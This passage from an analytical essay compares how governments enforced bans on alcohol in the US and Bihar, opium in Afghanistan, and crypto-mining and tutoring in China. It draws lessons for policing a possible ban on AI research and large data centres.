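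The ban's effect is also hard to isolate because cirrhosis deaths had begun to fall before 1920. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* accounts for state bans and earlier federal measures, and estimates that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by about 10–20 percent. Miron and Zwiebel's figures might suggest a larger effect, but cirrhosis need not fall in proportion to total drinking, particularly if the heaviest drinkers cut back least.

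The general pattern is better supported than any one percentage. In 1931 the Commission looked at hospital admissions, arrests and deaths, and it too concluded that drinking had risen steadily after the first few years but probably remained below its level before the ban. The similar levels of drinking just before and after repeal are harder to interpret. They could mean that the ban had very little effect by then, or that it had changed habits and the change lasted after repeal. The Depression had also left people with less money to spend on alcohol.

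### The ban in Bihar

During the 2015 state election, Bihar's chief minister, Nitish Kumar, promised to ban alcohol after women voters complained of domestic violence and asked for a ban. The resulting law goes further than US Prohibition, which did not make it a crime to buy a drink. It forbids anyone to "possess, purchase, sell or consume" alcohol, as quoted in the Indian magazine Frontline. At first, drinking in public carried a prison term of five to ten years. The government softened the law in 2018, for example by allowing bail for first offenders.

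Household surveys suggest that drinking fell sharply in Bihar. Chaudhuri, Jha and colleagues found in *Alcohol Ban and Crime* that average reported spending on alcohol dropped to nearly zero after April 2016, while spending in neighbouring Jharkhand, which had no ban, did not collapse. *Intoxicant Consumption Dynamics Under Alcohol Prohibition* also describes a substantial fall in reported spending, beginning as soon as the government announced the ban. However, people who could go to prison for drinking have reason to hide it from interviewers, so the real decline was probably smaller.

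Studies differ on whether Bihar's ban reduced crime. Dar and Sahay (2018), in *Designing Policy in Weak States*, found that crime increased, even excluding violations of the ban itself. They argued that the state had a fixed number of police, so enforcing prohibition left them less time for other crimes. Chaudhuri and colleagues, however, compared 38 districts in Bihar with 24 in Jharkhand and estimated that the ban reduced reported violent crime by 0.22 standard deviations, with no clear effect on non-violent crime.

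The disagreement is partly statistical. Chaudhuri and colleagues allowed each district to have its own underlying trend in crime, which they say the earlier study did not. They also dispute that the supply of police was fixed, because Bihar's force grew sharply in 2016. But the force then returned to its previous size, so this objection is weak for later years. Their main estimate is only significant at the 10 percent level, and the effect faded over time.

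The abstract of a later version of the Dar and Sahay paper (2022) reports an increase in rapes, suggests a "male backlash" as the cause and does not mention diverted police. The claim that the ban drew police away from other crimes is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin.

The evidence on domestic violence is more favourable to prohibition. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Luca, Owens and Sharma, which found that alcohol bans in Indian states were associated with less domestic violence. Salon's *Bihar, India banned alcohol nine years ago* (2025) quotes a person who denies that the ban has ended domestic abuse, but abuse could have fallen without ending. The study is also compatible with Dar and Sahay's result, since a ban could reduce violence by drunk husbands while other crimes rise.

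Illegal alcohol industries have survived bans whether or not people drank less. Officials in Bihar acknowledge that distilleries reappear within days of a raid, according to The Statesman (2025), and nearly all convictions are for drinking rather than for producing or trafficking alcohol. A majority of the US Commission had opposed punishing buyers partly because it expected a flood of petty cases. Under Bombay's earlier ban, according to Salon, some illegal distillers paid the police a monthly fee for protection and advance warning of raids. The city lifted the ban in 1963, citing the harm illicit liquor was doing to people's health.

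### Would a larger budget have worked?

There are two main explanations for the failure to enforce bans on alcohol. One is that governments spent too little on enforcement, or spent the money badly. The other is that alcohol is so easy to make, and so many people want it, that no affordable budget would have been enough.

The first explanation has a good deal of support. The United States had a record of untrained and dishonest agents, and Bihar seems to have been short of staff. An official told Kindle Magazine for *Stemming the Tide* that nearly half of the 1,500 constable posts in the state's excise department were vacant, although the department did most of the enforcement. The US Commission did not think Prohibition had been properly tested, and it recommended 60 percent more agents and twice as many investigators.

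People closer to the work wanted far more agents. The head of one state's police thought his state alone needed 1,000 federal agents, over a third of the entire national force. If all 48 states had needed as many, the force would have had to be about 17 times as large. Both money and training capacity limited hiring. The head of federal enforcement asked for only 500 new agents because he did not think he could train more in the time available.

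Evidence from Virginia and Kansas suggests that even determined state governments could not keep illegal alcohol out of their cities, and that underfunding was therefore not the only problem. Virginia had its own enforcement staff, strong political support and an unusually good federal administrator, but arrests for drunkenness in Richmond rose by more than a third in five years. Kansas had banned alcohol for half a century and had strict laws. Enforcement was fairly good in most of its rural counties but poor in several of its cities, and by 1930 deaths from alcoholism had returned to their 1917 level. This evidence is imperfect because stricter policing can itself increase arrests, and alcohol also came in from other states.

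The timing of the changes in drinking also counts against the idea that enforcement spending alone determined how much people drank. Consumption was lowest at the start of Prohibition, when the federal enforcement unit was small and about to lose most of its staff, and it rose while the budget doubled. The most likely reason is that closing the legal industry interrupted supply until illegal producers and smugglers organised. Higher spending probably did not cause the increase in drinking, since governments tend to spend more on enforcement where or when a problem is worse, as with deforestation in Brazil.

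Prices help explain why the agents made so little difference. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) found that Prohibition had a limited effect on drinking. Drinkers may not have cared much about price, the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or illegal suppliers may have avoided the law so cheaply that prices hardly rose. Miron found some support for the last explanation. The Commission likewise reported that people with money could buy good whisky almost everywhere at prices they could afford, although poorer drinkers often had to settle for cheap or even poisonous liquor.

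A larger and more honest force could have raised commercial suppliers' costs, but their profit margins were very high. The Commission reported that organised smugglers could make a profit if only one boatload in five got through. Smuggling would therefore still have been worthwhile if patrols had seized three-quarters of the boats, unless the courts added heavy penalties. Better coordination at Detroit reduced smuggling there, but much of it moved to other parts of the river border.

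Geography also mattered in Bihar, where Chaudhuri and colleagues found that violent crime fell much more in districts away from the state's borders. They attribute this to the difficulty of bringing alcohol that far. This suggests that a ban can have more effect where outside alcohol is harder to get, but it does not show what additional spending would achieve, because the districts differed in location rather than in budget.

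The second explanation is strongest for home production. A still fits in a kitchen, so it is harder to find than a field of opium poppies, which the Taliban later banned in Afghanistan. The ingredients also have lawful uses. US production of corn sugar, the main ingredient of much illegal whisky, increased sixfold between 1919 and 1929, and the growers and manufacturers who profited from selling it for whisky had a financial interest in weak enforcement. To stop home production, agents would have had to search private houses on a scale that the Constitution did not allow and the public would not have accepted. Even the Commission, which wanted to keep Prohibition, accepted that the government had to give up almost all enforcement in homes.

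The two explanations therefore apply to different parts of the supply. More money and better staff could probably have reduced smuggling, the diversion of industrial alcohol and large-scale brewing, but would have done little to reduce home production. Commercial supply also affected how much people made at home. By 1930 Americans were brewing less beer at home, partly because whisky had become so cheap. A successful campaign against commercial suppliers would probably have sent some of their customers back to home brewing, and neither the American nor the Indian evidence shows how many would have given up drinking instead.

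## How did a poor government in Afghanistan stop most opium growing?

Afghanistan is one of the poorest countries in the world, yet its government cut opium growing by about 95 percent in one season. Opium is the dried sap of the opium poppy and the raw material for heroin. The Taliban, an Islamist movement, banned the crop in 2000, during its first period in power, and again in April 2022, eight months after it retook the country. In the two decades between the bans, foreign donors spent billions of dollars trying to reduce opium growing, but cultivation grew. The case seriously challenges the view that enforcement depends mainly on money, although cultivation rose again in 2026.

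### How much land farmers planted

The United Nations estimates the area under poppy every year. The table shows its figures for selected harvests.

| Harvest | Area under poppy (hectares) | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 82,000 | Last crop before the first ban |
| 2001 | 8,000 | First ban in force |
| 2002 | 74,000 | After the fall of the Taliban |
| 2017 | 328,000 | Highest on record |
| 2021 | 177,000 | Last crop before the Taliban's return |
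| 2022 | 232,000 | Second ban announced during the harvest |
| 2023 | 10,800 | First season of enforcement |
| 2024 | 12,800 | Second season |
| 2025 | 10,200 | Third season |
| 2026 | 43,300 | Fourth season |

The first ban collapsed after a year, when the United States intervened in Afghanistan, so nobody knows whether it would have lasted. The second has run for four seasons. Its effect was greatest in the southern province of Helmand, which had grown more than half of the national crop. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* reports that Helmand had 122,045 hectares of poppy in 2022 and 142 in 2023.

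UNODC's analysts identify poppy on satellite images and normally check the results against field reports, because other crops can look similar from above. In northern Kandahar, UN teams visited many fields that appeared to contain poppy and found cumin. Analysts can tell the two apart by comparing images from different dates, since farmers usually harvest poppy earlier.

The 2026 estimate is less certain because UNODC could not take systematic measurements on the ground, as ABC Color's *Afganistán multiplica por cinco la producción de opio pese al veto* (2026) reported. The Taliban argue that UNODC failed to subtract the fields they had destroyed and that the true area was almost half as large, but UNODC replies that its figure already excludes those fields. Even the Taliban's figure would mean that cultivation roughly doubled in a year.

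Mistakes of this kind are too small to explain the fall in 2023. Higher prices are further evidence of the fall. A kilogram of dry opium usually cost less than $100 before the ban, but averaged $780 in 2024.

### What donors bought between the bans

The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which oversees US spending in the country, reported in 2018 that the United States had allocated about $8.6 billion to fighting the Afghan drug trade since 2002. That is around $540 million a year, compared with the $820 million or so a year that UNODC's estimates imply Afghan farmers earned from opium between 2008 and 2017. The American money paid for destroying crops, training special police units and courts, and helping farmers to grow something else. SIGAR concluded that none of these programmes had led to a lasting reduction in poppy cultivation.

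Cultivation might have grown even more without the money. But the programmes depended on a government that did not control much of the countryside, and some of its officials took bribes to leave fields alone. Donors were also trying to win a war, and destroying a village's crop could push its farmers towards the Taliban, who were then insurgents and taxed the opium trade.

Local successes often moved the crop elsewhere. David Mansfield, who has done fieldwork among Afghan poppy farmers since the 1990s, studied a programme that began in Helmand in 2008 and combined wheat seed and fertiliser with a threat to destroy poppy. Poppy cultivation fell in the irrigated area it covered. But landowners there needed fewer workers as a result, and many landless families moved to the nearby desert, where they drilled wells and planted more poppy.

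### How the Taliban enforced the second ban

Poppy is easy to police if a government controls the land. It grows in the open for months, farmers cannot move it, and neighbours know who planted it. The Taliban had commanders across most of the country after twenty years of war, so they did not need a new inspection agency to find growers. They could also destroy a crop or arrest its owner without waiting for a court.

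Timing also helped. Southern farmers were already harvesting when the Taliban announced the ban in April 2022, and the authorities let most of them finish. Serious enforcement began with the next crop, which farmers sow from about November. Mansfield, who combined interviews with satellite images from the mapping company Alcis, found that the Taliban concentrated on persuading and threatening farmers before they planted. Deterring planting takes fewer resources than destroying a crop, and a farmer who has not yet spent money on a field has less reason to fight.

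Destroying crops could not have been enough on its own. In 2025 a hectare of poppy brought in about $12,000 in Badakhshan, a mountainous province in the northeast, compared with about $800 for a hectare of wheat. If farmers risked only the loss of their crop, poppy would still earn more than wheat on average, before growing costs, unless the authorities destroyed more than 93 percent of it.

The Taliban fell far short of this. They reported destroying just over 4,000 hectares nationwide in 2025, most of it before the satellites took their images. If that figure is right (UNODC could not verify it), they destroyed about 30 percent of what farmers had planted. Most farmers must have had some other reason not to plant, and fear of arrest or violence is the obvious one. LiFO's *Αφγανιστάν* (2025) reports that in a UNODC household survey, 95 percent of farmers in Badakhshan and the northern province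 of Balkh said they had stopped because of the legal restrictions. Farmers have reason to be careful when asked about an illegal crop, but their answers are consistent with the calculation.

The Taliban also had to deal with landowners, who could have organised resistance. Mansfield, who studied both bans, describes enforcement as partly a negotiation with rural elites. During the first ban, the Taliban worked through tribal elders, some of whom expected foreign aid in return. The second ban greatly increased the value of opium that many large landowners in the south had in storage. The value of 100 kilograms rose from less than $10,000 before the ban to about $78,000 in 2024. Sharecroppers and labourers, who had the least power to object, lost the most because they usually had no stored opium.

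### Resistance in Badakhshan

The bans have been much less effective in Badakhshan. In 2001 it had most of the country's remaining poppy, largely because the Taliban's opponents still held much of the province. After the second ban, cultivation there fell from 4,305 hectares in 2022 to 1,573 in 2023, but rose to 7,408 in 2024. Farms there are small, and few families had much opium to sell while they waited for prices or policy to change.

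When the authorities came to destroy fields between May and July 2025, farmers blocked roads and burned tractors. UNODC cites reports that around a dozen civilians died in the clashes. The authorities temporarily suspended the operation and shut down internet access. More people died during protests in May and June 2026.

UNODC also found that the Taliban's reported crop destruction in 2025 was modest in Badakhshan, the province with the most poppy, and more intense, relative to cultivation, in provinces such as Helmand. This may be because the work was easier in the south, or because little poppy was left there to destroy. Coercion was evidently much harder where the Taliban had weak local control and farmers had no other means of support.

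### Lost income and displacement

Rural Afghans bore most of the ban's cost. Farmers' income from opium sales fell from about $1.36 billion in 2022 to $113 million in 2023. Opium had provided up to half the income of households that grew it. According to Euronews' *Afghan farmers suffer heavy losses after Taliban ban opium poppy cultivation* (2025), 85 percent of families surveyed in northern provinces had been unable to replace the income they lost. Drought and the return of about four million Afghans from neighbouring countries, many of whom needed work, made the problem worse.

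A richer government might have compensated these farmers. UNODC estimated in 2025 that supporting alternative livelihoods would cost around $500 million, but donors and the Taliban had funded only 10 percent of this, according to NDTV Profit's *'Without Opium, We Cannot Afford Food'* (2026). The ban was cheap for the state partly because the state left farmers to bear the loss.

Some cultivation seems to have moved abroad. *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (Bjelica, 2026) draws on interviews with two Afghans who had gone to Pakistan and Iran to grow poppy. UNODC reported that two countries near Afghanistan destroyed 13,200 hectares of poppy in 2023, up from 5,868 in 2022. The increase suggests that more poppy was grown there but doesn't prove it, because police can also destroy more of a crop by trying harder.

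Myanmar is weaker evidence of displacement, even though it overtook Afghanistan as the largest opium producer. Its cultivation reached 53,100 hectares in 2025, but Mishra (2025), in *Myanmar*, describes an upward trend since 2020, before the Afghan ban. Mishra links this trend to conflict and economic collapse.

Heroin users abroad felt the ban much later than Afghan farmers did, because traffickers could sell opium from earlier harvests. In June 2026, UNODC's best estimate was that stocks in Afghanistan could last until the end of that year (KabulNow, 2026). A ban on production can therefore succeed for several years before it has much effect on consumption.

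### The 2026 increase

It is now unclear whether the ban will last. Opium production rose fivefold in 2026, to just under 1,500 tonnes, and 16 of the country's 34 provinces grew significant amounts of poppy, up from 11 the year before. Better rain explains part of the increase, since the average yield rose from 29 to about 34 kilograms per hectare, but it doesn't explain why the planted area grew fourfold.

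The increase seems to have come from far more farmers being willing to take the risk of planting, rather than from a drop in eradication. The Taliban reported destroying 22,000 hectares in 2026, more than five times the figure for 2025. If this is accurate, and UNODC is right that its estimate already excludes these fields, farmers planted about 65,000 hectares in 2026, compared with fewer than 14,000 in 2025. By these figures, the authorities destroyed about a third of the crop in both years.

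Poverty is the most likely reason. After three seasons without poppy, many households had run down their savings or gone into debt. According to Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), farmers told Reuters that wheat barely covered its costs and that cotton prices had fallen by about two-thirds, which they blamed on Pakistan closing its border in late 2025. Opium still sold for about $500 a kilogram, at least five times its usual price before the ban. Because the ban had raised the price, successful enforcement made planting more tempting.

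Some farmers had also learned to hide the crop in small plots inside cereal fields or walled compounds, and others planted and harvested at different times to avoid detection, according to Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026). These methods would have been impractical for the huge fields once planted in Helmand, but they work for a family that needs only a little income.

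UNODC says it is too early to tell whether the increase is temporary, according to ABC News' *UN reports a sharp rise in Afghanistan poppy cultivation* (2026). The area under poppy is still less than a fifth of what it was in 2022, and the Taliban still have a strong reason to enforce the ban because they cite it when seeking international recognition. But their foreign minister, Amir Khan Muttaqi, has asked other countries to help provide farmers with another source of income, which suggests that the government does not expect to maintain the ban by force alone.

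### What coercion can replace

Afghanistan shows that a government with very little money and a weak administration can enforce a ban if it has enough coercive capacity in the right places. The Taliban could enforce theirs by seeing a poppy field, knowing whose it was and making a credible threat, without having to issue licences, audit accounts or win court cases.

The ban added little to the Taliban's costs because they had built up their forces over two decades of war and would have kept many of those men under arms anyway. A poor government without such forces could not copy the policy simply by deciding to be ruthless. A democracy could not lawfully copy much of it, and the deaths in Badakhshan are a reason it should not want to.

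Bans are also harder to enforce on activities that are easy to hide. The Taliban banned all narcotics, including methamphetamine, a synthetic stimulant that producers can make indoors. Opium cultivation collapsed, but officials around Afghanistan seized methamphetamine more often than before. Its price within the country also fell from between $600 and $850 a kilogram to below $600, which suggests that supply had increased. UNODC has not established whether the extra supply came from Afghan laboratories or from abroad, so this evidence does not prove that the Taliban failed to close the laboratories. But their success against poppy did not extend to the wider drug market, and UNODC warns that criminal groups may turn to synthetic drugs partly because they are hard to detect.

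The same difference matters for a ban on AI research. Coercion like the Taliban's might close a very large data centre, but a government could have armed men in every district and still not know that a few researchers were working on more efficient training methods.

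## How completely did China shut down cryptocurrency mining and private tutoring?

In 2021 China banned two large industries. It moved against cryptocurrency mining in May and June, and in July it outlawed for-profit tutoring in school subjects for children aged about 6 to 15. Its government has far more administrative capacity than the Taliban, with detailed records, state-owned power companies and officials in every county. The large firms in both industries closed or changed their business within months, but miners and tutors continued to operate on a smaller scale and less visibly.

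### How an order travels from Beijing

The central government usually leaves the enforcement of its orders to lower levels of government. In September 2021 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, and ten other bodies issued a notice against cryptocurrency mining. Under the notice, the central government coordinates, provinces take overall responsibility, and cities and counties find and close the mines. The People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading*, from the same month, is also addressed to the governments of all provinces.

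This system allows Beijing to ban something nationwide without creating a new inspectorate, but Beijing relies on reports from the same officials whose work it wants to check. Those officials may have reasons to enforce a ban slowly. Some local governments had offered tax breaks and cheap electricity to mines because the mines brought jobs and raised local output. A county that closed its mines lost those jobs and that output, while the cut in carbon emissions mainly served national goals.

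Local officials take orders seriously because their superiors decide who gets promoted, but a county receives many orders at once, and its leaders tend to concentrate on the ones superiors can measure. The political scientists Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li described this pattern in rural China in the 1990s, when officials strictly enforced birth quotas and tax collection but neglected rules that were harder to check. Officials can also comply on paper by closing the registered mines, reporting success and not looking for others. Delaying can make sense too, because many campaigns lose momentum. Such weak enforcement resembles what Holland calls forbearance, except that the officials are defying their superiors rather than courting voters.

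Beijing tried to change these incentives. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that the ban on new mines would count in assessments of how well governments save energy. Provinces had already acted at different speeds. According to Fortune (2021), Inner Mongolia banned mining in May and Xinjiang ordered miners in one industrial hub to shut down in June. Yunnan at first targeted only mines that bought cheap electricity directly from power stations, which would force them onto the state grid, where the authorities could more easily cut them off later.

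### Cutting off the mines

Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies record transactions and issue new coins through mining. Miners' machines compete to solve a numerical puzzle by trial and error, and the winner receives coins. Each guess is called a hash, and the hashrate is the number of guesses per second. It is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one exahash is a billion billion guesses. Miners use specialised chips that do little else, and their main running cost is electricity.

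A power company can easily spot a large mine, because it uses a great deal of electricity at a nearly constant rate, and can shut it down remotely. Hong Kong Free Press (2021) reported that in June 2021 the province of Sichuan, one of the main mining regions, told power companies to cut power to all mines within days. The province also ordered local governments to search for suspected mines, and a former miner said that working groups had come to check that he had removed his machines. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) described a platform that Inner Mongolia opened for the public to report mines.

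The September notice added a surcharge of 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour for existing mines while they were being closed. Sichuan charged an extra 2 yuan and Inner Mongolia an extra 1 yuan. Businesses in those provinces normally pay about 0.6 to 0.8 yuan, so a Sichuan mine that bought power openly would have paid around four times the usual price.

Some miners used public buildings, where electricity is often subsidised. Fortune (2022) reported that Beijing said it would check schools, hospitals and other public institutions for mining. The NDRC planned to focus on industrial-scale mines and state-owned organisations, and was considering punitive electricity prices for people who mined on household tariffs, according to *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (Ouyang, 2021).

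Other miners disguised their operations as cloud-computing or data centres, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. In 2022 Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization and the city's planning agency told every data-centre operator in the city to check its own premises and sign a pledge not to mine. Operators that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record. This let the city reach hundreds of companies with little effort, but it relied on them to report themselves.

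The courts helped enforce the mining ban at almost no cost to the enforcement budget. In one case, a company sued for 5.3 million yuan of lost mining income after power cuts stopped its machines. The court declared the underlying contract void, and the Supreme People's Court published the case as a model for other judges. Mining is not in itself a crime in China, so miners do not necessarily risk prison, but they can no longer count on a court to help if a partner cheats them.

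### Was mining ever at zero?

The best-known estimates come from the University of Cambridge. The table combines them with later figures from Hashrate Index, the data service of the mining company Luxor.

| Period | China's share of world hashrate (%) | Hashrate in China (EH/s) | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5 | – | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46 | – | Cambridge |
| May 2021 | 44 | 71 | Cambridge |
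| July and August 2021 | 0 | 0 | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22 | 30 | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21 | 40 | Cambridge |
| Late 2025 | 14 | 145 | Hashrate Index |
| Mid-2026 | 12 | 115 | Hashrate Index |

China's share of bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*), so the ban cannot explain the whole decline since 2019.

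The zero is almost certainly wrong. Most miners join a pool, a service that combines the work of many machines and divides the coins. Pools can see each miner's internet address, which normally reveals the country. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, three or four pools covering 32 to 38 percent of the world's hashrate supplied country totals based on these addresses, and the researchers extrapolated from this sample. But miners can appear to be in another country by routing their traffic through a server there. Germany and Ireland together appeared to have about 9 percent of world mining in August 2021, although the researchers knew of no significant mines in either.

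In September, China's reported share of Bitcoin mining jumped from zero to 22 percent. In *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance considered this implausibly fast, because miners would have needed time to find or build hidden sites on that scale. More probably, many had kept mining in China behind foreign servers and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. Miners also earn slightly more by using a nearby server, because network delays can make them lose a reward.

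Even so, most of the machines probably stopped for a time. Researchers can estimate the world's total hashrate from how quickly the network solves its puzzles, and miners cannot distort the estimate by changing their internet addresses. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) notes that the total fell by 38 percent, close to China's share before the crackdown. If mining elsewhere held steady, only about a seventh of Chinese capacity can have kept running. By September the reported Chinese hashrate was 43 percent of its level in May, so some miners had probably restarted over the summer.

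Hashrate Index combines pool data with sales of mining machines and information about the software they run, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*. False internet addresses should therefore distort its figures less than Cambridge's, but they are still estimates, so small differences between the two sets mean little.

Whether mining in China has shrunk since the ban depends on the measure. By mid-2026 China's share of global mining was just over a quarter of what it had been in May 2021, but its hashrate was over 60 percent higher. The higher hashrate means that miners have been able to replace their equipment despite the ban. They do not necessarily use more electricity than before, because newer machines make many more guesses with the same amount.

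### Where the machines went

Chinese miners were used to moving. During the 2020 rainy season, when hydropower in Sichuan was cheap, the province's share of the country's mining rose from 15 to 61 percent, while Xinjiang's fell from 55 to 10 percent. After the ban, miners shipped their machines abroad in containers. *The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021) lists the main locations of mining in August 2021 as the United States (43 exahashes per second), Kazakhstan (22) and Canada (12).

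Not all of this growth came from Chinese machines, because the US share was already rising before the crackdown, but the timing suggests that many of them moved abroad. Between April and August, the US share doubled from 17 to 35 percent, and Kazakhstan's rose from 8 to 18 percent. The world's hashrate had almost fully recovered by late December and set a record in February 2022. China had reduced mining within its borders but delayed it worldwide by only about six months. The Cambridge researchers also cited a study suggesting that the move had worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint.

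Kazakhstan welcomed miners only briefly. After repeated power cuts, its government raised taxes on them and began to close unregistered mines. By mid-2026 the country had dropped out of the world's top ten mining countries.

The ban also rewarded miners who kept mining. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of its puzzles so that it issues coins at a roughly steady rate, however many machines are mining. When 38 percent of the world's hashrate disappears, each remaining machine eventually earns about 60 percent more coins. Bitcoin's price had halved since April 2021, which offset much of this gain in money terms, and the advantage faded as the displaced machines came back online. But for a few months, Chinese miners who could hide had a reason to keep mining, much as Afghan farmers later had a reason to keep growing poppies when the opium ban raised prices.

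### Tolerated mines in Xinjiang

Much of China's remaining mining seems to be in Xinjiang, a large, thinly populated region in the northwest. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) mentioned rumours of police raids there, when China's estimated share of global Bitcoin mining had edged up to 14 percent. In December, Harper's *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (2025) cited industry sources who said that inspections ordered by the central government had shut down at least 400,000 machines with a combined hashrate of about 100 EH/s.

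This was probably a large overestimate. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) found from figures for each pool that the steepest falls were in pools that mainly serve North America, where cold weather had led miners to cut their power use. Most pools recovered within days, and the lasting loss that might be due to Xinjiang was about 20 EH/s. Some miners may have switched off while inspectors were nearby and then started again.

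TheEnergyMag also suggested that the authorities had tolerated remote mines as long as the operators kept quiet, and that the inspections may have followed some operators' boasts on social media. If so, local officials knew about the mines and acted only because the mines had drawn outside attention. This fits Saavedra's explanation of why his letters reduced illegal mining in Colombia.

In February 2026 the central bank and other agencies renewed the ban. Fakti.bg's *China confirms ban on cryptocurrency transactions and mining* reported that the agencies held regional authorities responsible for any return of mining. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, attributed an 8 percent fall in China's hashrate over the past year partly to enforcement in Xinjiang. But Bitcoin's price had halved since October 2025, and miners everywhere were switching off old machines. China's hashrate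 fell 4 percent in the latest quarter, less than the 6 percent fall worldwide, so there is little sign that enforcement was the main cause of the decline.

### The end of the tutoring chains

Tutoring was a much bigger part of Chinese life than mining. Entrance exams largely decide which children go to an academic high school and later to a good university, and many parents paid for extra lessons to keep up with other families. The government wanted to reduce the pressure on children and the expense for parents, and it saw the expense as one reason couples were having fewer babies.

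The Communist Party and the central government published the tutoring rules on 24 July 2021. Local authorities had to stop licensing new companies that taught school subjects to children in the nine years of compulsory education, and existing companies had to become non-profit organisations. The rules barred these companies from raising money on the stock market or from foreign investors. They also forbade lessons at weekends and during holidays, when most children had time for them, and required local governments to control fees.

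When news of the rules leaked on 23 July, before the official announcement, the New York share prices of the three best-known tutoring companies fell in a day by 71 percent (TAL), 63 percent (Gaotu) and 54 percent (New Oriental). New Oriental's founder later wrote that in 2021 the company lost 90 percent of its market value and 80 percent of its revenue, and dismissed 60,000 people.

By February 2022, according to the Ministry of Education, the number of in-person tutoring companies covered by the rules had fallen from 124,000 to 9,728, and the number of online ones from 263 to 34. Local officials were well placed to close them because the companies had licences, premises and bank accounts, and the ministry could rank provinces by how many they had closed. But the figures cover only companies, so they leave out lessons that individual teachers give in families' homes.

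### Tutoring behind closed doors

Many tutors kept teaching in private homes and cafés. Some families hired live-in tutors and called them nannies, and some centres taught mathematics under names such as "logical thinking". Nobody has a reliable count of these lessons. In a survey by Beijing Normal University in early 2022, more than 80 percent of students reported no outside tutoring in school subjects. Surveys before the ban used different definitions and put participation at anywhere from under 40 to about 75 percent, so the size of the fall is unclear. Families also had a reason to hide illegal lessons, as drinkers in Bihar did to hide alcohol.

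The evidence on prices consists mostly of interviews. One mother in Shanghai told Bloomberg in 2023 that her children's lessons cost about 50% more than before the crackdown. Tutors may have charged more because of the risk, but private lessons would have cost more anyway, because one family now paid for an hour that twenty families used to share. The ban therefore probably affected poorer families most, even though it was partly meant to save parents money.

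From October 2023, new rules allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan for unlicensed tutoring. Officials then became more lenient as the economy slowed. In August 2024 the central government listed education and training among the services it wanted people to spend more on. In October 2024 Reuters reported that the authorities were quietly letting tutoring businesses grow again. The 2021 rules remained in force.

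New Oriental also recovered. Its revenue in the year to May 2024 was about $4.3 billion, slightly more than in the last year before the ban. It had moved into permitted activities such as courses in non-school subjects, help for students who wanted to study abroad, and online food sales. The government had forced the company out of its old business, but much of the demand for education outside school remained.

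Small operators survived in both industries because they had customers and were hard to detect. Tutors have to trust local families, any of whom could report the lessons, though families have little reason to. Miners sell to a worldwide market and need no local customers, but they need a lot of electricity, so they usually have to trust someone at a power station or in local government to ignore the mine. Tougher supervision of local officials could therefore do more against mining than against tutoring.

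### How much mining sites resemble AI data centres

Cryptocurrency mines and AI data centres are both buildings full of specialised chips that use a lot of electricity. Companies are converting some mines into AI data centres, and Philpot reports that publicly listed mining companies have announced over $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing. A government that can find and disconnect a large mine can therefore probably do the same to a large AI data centre. A few companies design most of the chips for each, which gives governments another point of control, and some governments already restrict exports of advanced AI chips.

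China's illegal miners still use so much power that relying on electricity alone to enforce a ban looks risky. The figures Harper reported imply about 13 megawatts for each exahash per second (EH/s). At that rate, China's 115 EH/s would need about 1.5 gigawatts, the output of a large nuclear reactor, and more if the machines are older. By comparison, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which developers have widely used to train AI, need roughly 130 megawatts before cooling, so illegal miners in China may be using enough electricity for ten such clusters.

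An AI cluster would be much harder to hide than a mining operation of the same size, because its chips have to work together. Each mining machine works independently, so an operator can spread a thousand of them over fifty sheds and lose almost no output. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so developers normally put them in the same building or in a few sites with very fast connections. Researchers are trying to make training work over slower links, and if they succeed, AI clusters would be easier to split up and hide.

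AI equipment is also harder to move to a new site. A mining machine needs little more than power, ventilation and a basic internet connection, while large AI clusters need complex cooling and networks. A ban in one country could still push AI developers abroad, but they would probably take longer to restart than the miners who left China did.

AI would also be harder to police than mining because its hardware has permitted uses. Mining machines have almost no other use, so an inspector who finds a hall full of them can conclude that it is a mine. AI chips also run scientific simulations and existing AI products, and the same building might do permitted work in the morning and a banned training run at night. Inspectors would therefore need access to records of what the chips were doing.

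The world's total hashrate is also a running public measure of how much mining is happening, so researchers could tell that many Chinese machines had stopped. AI training has no such measure, so if a government claimed to have closed its AI data centres, other countries would have to check by inspection or intelligence.

Research on AI methods has more in common with tutoring than with mining, since it depends mainly on skilled people who can work almost anywhere. But closing the tutoring companies made private tutors more valuable to parents, while closing large data centres would make some private AI research less valuable, because researchers could no longer test their ideas at full scale.

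## What can a government stop by paying firms to close or by withdrawing research funds?

China cut off miners' electricity, and the Taliban threatened farmers with arrest. A government can also use money to end an activity, either by paying an industry to close or by no longer funding work it wants to stop. Payment changes the deterrence condition. A firm that receives money only if it closes will comply when:

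payment for closing + probability of punishment × penalty > gain from breaking the ban

In the earlier example, 500 firms each gained $2 million a year and faced a $10 million penalty, and deterring them required inspections that cost $5 million a year. If the government also paid each firm $1.5 million a year to stay closed, the probability of punishment needed to deter them would fall from 0.2 to 0.05. Inspections would then cost about $1.3 million a year, but the payments would cost $750 million a year. Saving on inspectors is a poor reason to compensate an industry. Better reasons are that a court may require it, or that the industry is strong enough to block the ban without it.

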